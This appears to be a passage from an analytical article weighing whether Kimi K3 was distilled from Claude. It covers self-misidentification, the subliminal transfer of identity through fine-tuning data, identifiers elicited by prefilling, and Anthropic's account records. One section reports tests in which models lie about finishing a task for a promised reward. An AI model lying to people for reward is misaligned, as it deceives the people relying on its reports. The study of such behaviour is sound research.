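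A model that gives the wrong name for itself wasn't necessarily distilled from the model it names. Claude has called itself DeepSeek, but a commenter on the survey considers it extremely unlikely that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek. The commenter adds that some models trained on text from before 2022 claim to be Siri or Alexa when their fine-tuning data gives them no name. Those models can't have learned their behavior from Siri, so they must have picked up the name from text about AI assistants.

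The survey also gives a rough denominator for the likelihood ratio, which is the roughly 35% of models that gave a wrong name at least once. Even if every distilled model gave a wrong name, the ratio would be only 1/0.35 ≈ 2.8, which raises a 10% probability of distillation to about 24%. The ratio for K3 is probably higher, because naming Claude is more specific than giving any wrong name, and some of the 36 models may have learned from a competitor's outputs.

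Kimi K2.5's result matters for the third claim because the model introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi" months before Fable existed. Fable therefore didn't cause K2.5's habit, and K3 may have picked up the same habit from data that Moonshot used for both models.

### Removing the name doesn't remove the habit

Some people took K3's mistake as evidence against deliberate distillation. If Moonshot had secretly trained K3 on Claude's answers, they argued, it could have replaced "Claude" with "Kimi" in the text.

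*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment that undermines this argument. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* starts from everyday questions and answers by several teacher models, with every question or answer that mentioned an AI model or company taken out. The researchers fine-tuned openly available models on 1,000 of the remaining pairs, then asked them 22 identity questions, eight times each. These are the results for the base model of OLMo 3 32B:

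| Answers used for fine-tuning | Calls itself Claude | Calls itself GPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 25.6% |
| Written by people | 2.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.8% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.0% | not given |

The base model had probably already learned from web text to associate Claude's writing style with the name Claude, so training on that style also taught it to use the name. When the researchers had another model rewrite the Sonnet 4 answers in "caveman" English, nearly all of the effect disappeared in two of the three models tested. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the 66 percentage points remained, so the content of the answers seems to have mattered too for that model.

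So Moonshot could have removed every mention of Claude from its training data and still produced a model that sometimes calls itself Claude. But the experiment also weakens the accusation, because a public dataset of Claude's answers, or a contractor who used Claude to write examples, would have the same effect as a secret collection programme. Even before further training, with no Claude answers added, the base model called itself Claude in 4% of samples.

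The same experiment casts doubt on Greenblatt's reference models as controls. Two Qwen 3.5 base models often called themselves Qwen before any fine-tuning, which suggests that Alibaba had put the name into their pretraining data. This pretraining may keep a Qwen model from calling itself Claude, however much Claude text it was trained on. A GPT model is no better as a control. Most of the base models called themselves GPT more often than any other name, so web text alone would make a GPT model more likely to name itself correctly.

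DeepSeek's model was reportedly the only other one in Greenblatt's comparison to call itself Claude. This is consistent with distillation, which Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek of, but it is also consistent with weak training on the model's own name. Moonshot may have trained K3 harder against naming OpenAI than against naming Anthropic. When K3 reasons about who made it, it mentions OpenAI as a company to avoid naming three times as often as it mentions Anthropic. This difference could explain why it still calls itself Claude.

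Fine-tuning on the same answers affected finished assistants very unevenly. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, while one large Qwen model called itself Claude in 4.0% of samples after training on human answers and in 40.3% after training on Sonnet 4's. The researchers ran each setup only once. They call direct identity questions weak evidence of distillation, because web text can lead a model to give a wrong name and later training can suppress it.

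### The dated model names

Greenblatt found a more specific trace by prefilling K3's answers, which means writing the first words and letting the model continue. K3 then produced identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which software uses to request a particular version of Claude. Claude models don't give these identifiers for themselves. People who find this persuasive argue that the identifiers appear in records of API requests but not in ordinary chats, so K3 must have trained on such records.

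The strings also appear in public documentation and in the code of programs that call Claude. K3 is strong at coding, and its training cutoff is reportedly early 2026, so it could have learned a November 2025 identifier from public pages. The Claude model's failure to produce the identifier would also be expected in that case, because Anthropic chose it when the model was finished or nearly so, and the model is unlikely to have read it in text collected earlier.

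The report that K3 did this only for Claude is more telling, because public code also contains OpenAI's identifiers. If other coding models with equally recent training data complete both companies' identifiers equally well, something specific to K3 would have to explain the difference, and API records would be a good candidate. Without that comparison, the identifiers are better evidence that K3's training data included Claude-related text than of how Moonshot got it.

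They also can't show which Claude model was involved. In the experiment with the names removed, fine-tuned models mostly named older, better-known models from the teacher's family. A Qwen model trained on Sonnet 4's answers said it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If K3 names Opus 4.5, it could have been trained on answers from an earlier Claude model, a later one, or no Claude model at all.

### Whether K3 behaves like Claude

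The persona study also tested whether K3 had learned Claude as a separate character that a prompt could bring out. The researchers gave seven models a one-line system prompt that assigned an identity, such as "You are Claude", and compared their behaviour with and without it. One test was whether a model would lie for a promised reward. In one scenario, a hiring manager asks the model whether it has finished summarising a document that it never received.

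Telling GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, that it was Claude reduced its lying from between 63% and 69% of trials to 22%. On politically sensitive topics, its share of uncensored answers rose from 17% to 85%. Most of the drop in lying was not specific to Claude, because telling GLM that it was ChatGPT, or just a helpful assistant, had a similar effect. But its wording also moved towards Claude's. The table shows how often three habits appeared in the models' answers to the lying scenarios.

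| Habit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GLM | GLM as Claude | K3 | K3 as Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 12% | 42% | 11% | 11% |
| Uses "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 28% | 69% | 56% | 48% |
| Uses an em dash | 0% | 92% | 54% | 93% | 95% | 92% |

K3's style barely changed with the prompt. It accepted the name Claude in only 5 of 10 runs, although it had volunteered that name in 4 of 10. It lied in about 1% of trials with or without the prompt. The censorship test provided little evidence about K3 because Moonshot's service blocked 40 of the 48 requests before they reached the model.

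The researchers conclude that any Claude material in K3's training had merged into its ordinary assistant persona. The table only weakly supports even this. K3 says "genuinely" more often than GPT-5.2 or GLM does, but it uses Claude's typical opening about as rarely as GLM does and em dashes about as often as GPT-5.2 does. The researchers picked these habits by hand and describe the comparison as exploratory.

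K3's honesty resembles Claude's, but GPT-5.2 also almost never lied in these scenarios. On personality questionnaires, K3 was statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6 on seven of eight measures, and GLM matched Sonnet almost as well. Developers all try to make their assistants polite, cautious and honest, which is enough to explain such resemblances.

These results don't count strongly against distillation. A model can be trained on Claude's answers without developing a separate Claude character, and Jang and colleagues found that fairly little further training can hide a teacher's style in small student models. The study also compared K3 with Sonnet 4.6, so it could easily have missed distillation from Fable if Fable has different habits.

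Conversely, a student model can pick up its teacher's name without its opinions. The Qwen model that called itself Claude in 40.3% of samples was asked about Taiwan five times and described it as an inalienable part of China every time, although its teacher had called Taiwan's status contested.

Jan Betley, a researcher quoted by thezvi, reports that both K3 and Claude give a lower probability that the AI bubble will burst when asked about investing in Anthropic. This may add little independent evidence to the identity tests, because a model that partly identifies as Claude might favour Claude's maker for that reason alone. An August 2026 study found K3 closer than comparison models to the hidden reasoning of other developers' models. According to the study, this does not establish that distillation caused the similarity.

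### Anthropic's account records

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, gives evidence about access to Claude that doesn't depend on similar outputs. Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude through fake accounts. The Insider reports that Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, out of more than 16 million from over 24,000 accounts across the three companies.

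Shared web text can't explain these figures, because training a model on the same pages as Claude doesn't create accounts with Anthropic. The innocent explanations are that Anthropic attributed the accounts to the wrong company, or that Moonshot used Claude for something other than training.

Some of the exchanges may not have come from Moonshot, because unofficial resellers could have pooled its requests with those of unrelated customers behind the same accounts. Ordinary testing probably doesn't explain the volume, since 3.4 million exchanges are enough to run a 500-question benchmark 6,800 times. Programming is a more plausible alternative to distillation, because coding tools send many requests. If 200 engineers each sent 100 requests a day, they would reach 3.4 million in 170 days. Anthropic can read the requests and classed them as distillation, but outsiders can't check that judgement.

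Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with Moonshot and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and it argues in its post that distillation makes Chinese progress look like proof that the restrictions don't work. The figures could still be accurate, but they would be more convincing if a party without such an interest had examined the logs. Since April, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have shared data on attempts to copy their models through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Matching records from OpenAI and Google could help confirm who was behind the accounts, although both companies also compete with Moonshot.

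If the figures are right, Moonshot had enough material to shape a model's style. The 3.4 million exchanges are 3,400 times as many as the 1,000 answers used in the experiment with the names removed. But the records of what Claude sent to the accounts couldn't show which exchanges, if any, Moonshot put into K3's training data. Because Anthropic made the allegation in February, the exchanges came from earlier Claude models, not from Fable.

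### Fifteen days

Xian objected that K3 launched on 15 July, only two weeks after Fable became public on 1 July. Other accounts date K3's launch to 16 July. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. ASCII.jp also reports doubts that large-scale distillation was possible in so short a time.

His dates leave out Fable's first launch in June. Fable was then suspended and returned on 1 July, so Moonshot could have started collecting outputs before July. But even if Fable launched on 1 June, Moonshot would have had only about six weeks before K3's release, including the suspension.

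K3's training cutoff is in early 2026, so its pretraining text predates Fable, and K3 can't have gotten most of its knowledge from Fable. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the last weeks of post-training, a possibility that Xian's joke doesn't address. Fine-tuning on a modest number of answers can be quick, and Kratsios said that Moonshot distilled Fable for K3's development, not that it built the whole model afterwards.

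It is also unclear how much of K3's performance has to be explained by distillation. K3's preliminary score on a broad index of capabilities from the research group Epoch AI was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, according to thezvi. K3 was also much larger than its predecessors, which would be expected to improve its performance. But earlier Chinese models may also have learned from American ones, so the trend doesn't reliably show how well K3 would have done without distillation.

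thezvi, who thinks that distillation from Claude is clearly part of the story and that much of it probably came from Fable, also quotes an estimate by Gavin Leech. Leech attributes 15% of K3's outsized benchmark gains to Claude. Only 3 points of this come from imitating Claude's outputs. Another 5 come from having frontier models grade K3's own synthetic data, and 7 from using such models to choose among K3's attempts. These numbers are guesses, but if most of Claude's effect did come through judging, a search for its phrasing in K3's answers could easily miss it.

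Some people thought K3's weakness in security was a sign that it had been trained on Fable's answers. One tester found K3 worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of his security benchmarks. Fable refuses many security tasks, so a model trained on its answers would get little practice at them. But another user suggested that Moonshot might have left such tasks out of the training data, and a third had seen the same weakness in every openly available model. A separate private test rated K3 about level with GPT-5.5 on security. The weakness can't show that K3 learned from Fable, because other models share it and not every test finds it.

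Anthropic's later reporting gives the Fable claim some indirect support. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The introduction says that one illicit distillation case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model (Mythos is a related line of Claude models), without naming the company responsible. This makes it more plausible that someone was distilling Anthropic's newest models in this period, but it doesn't by itself connect Moonshot or K3 to the case.

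### How far each claim is supported

K3 very likely trained on some text that Claude wrote. Such text was easy to find on the web by early 2026, and K3's use of Claude's name and version identifiers fits this well. But most large models with recent training data probably trained on some of Claude's text too, and it would be unsurprising for K3 to have done so even if Moonshot had never opened an account with Anthropic.

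Deliberate, large-scale distillation is plausible, and more likely than not if Anthropic attributed the accounts correctly. That judgement rests mainly on the account records. K3's outputs add only a little evidence, because public Claude text and weak training on K3's own name could explain most of what testers found. Someone who distrusts Anthropic's records altogether would have only a suspicion about Moonshot, without strong evidence.

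The claim about Fable has the least public support. The 3.4 million exchanges came too early to have involved Fable, Kimi K2.5 was already calling itself Claude, and none of the published tests of K3's outputs distinguishes Fable from older Claude models. Kratsios may have had good evidence, such as records of Moonshot's access to Fable in June and July, but he didn't publish it. Given the dates, he could be right about the last stage of K3's training.
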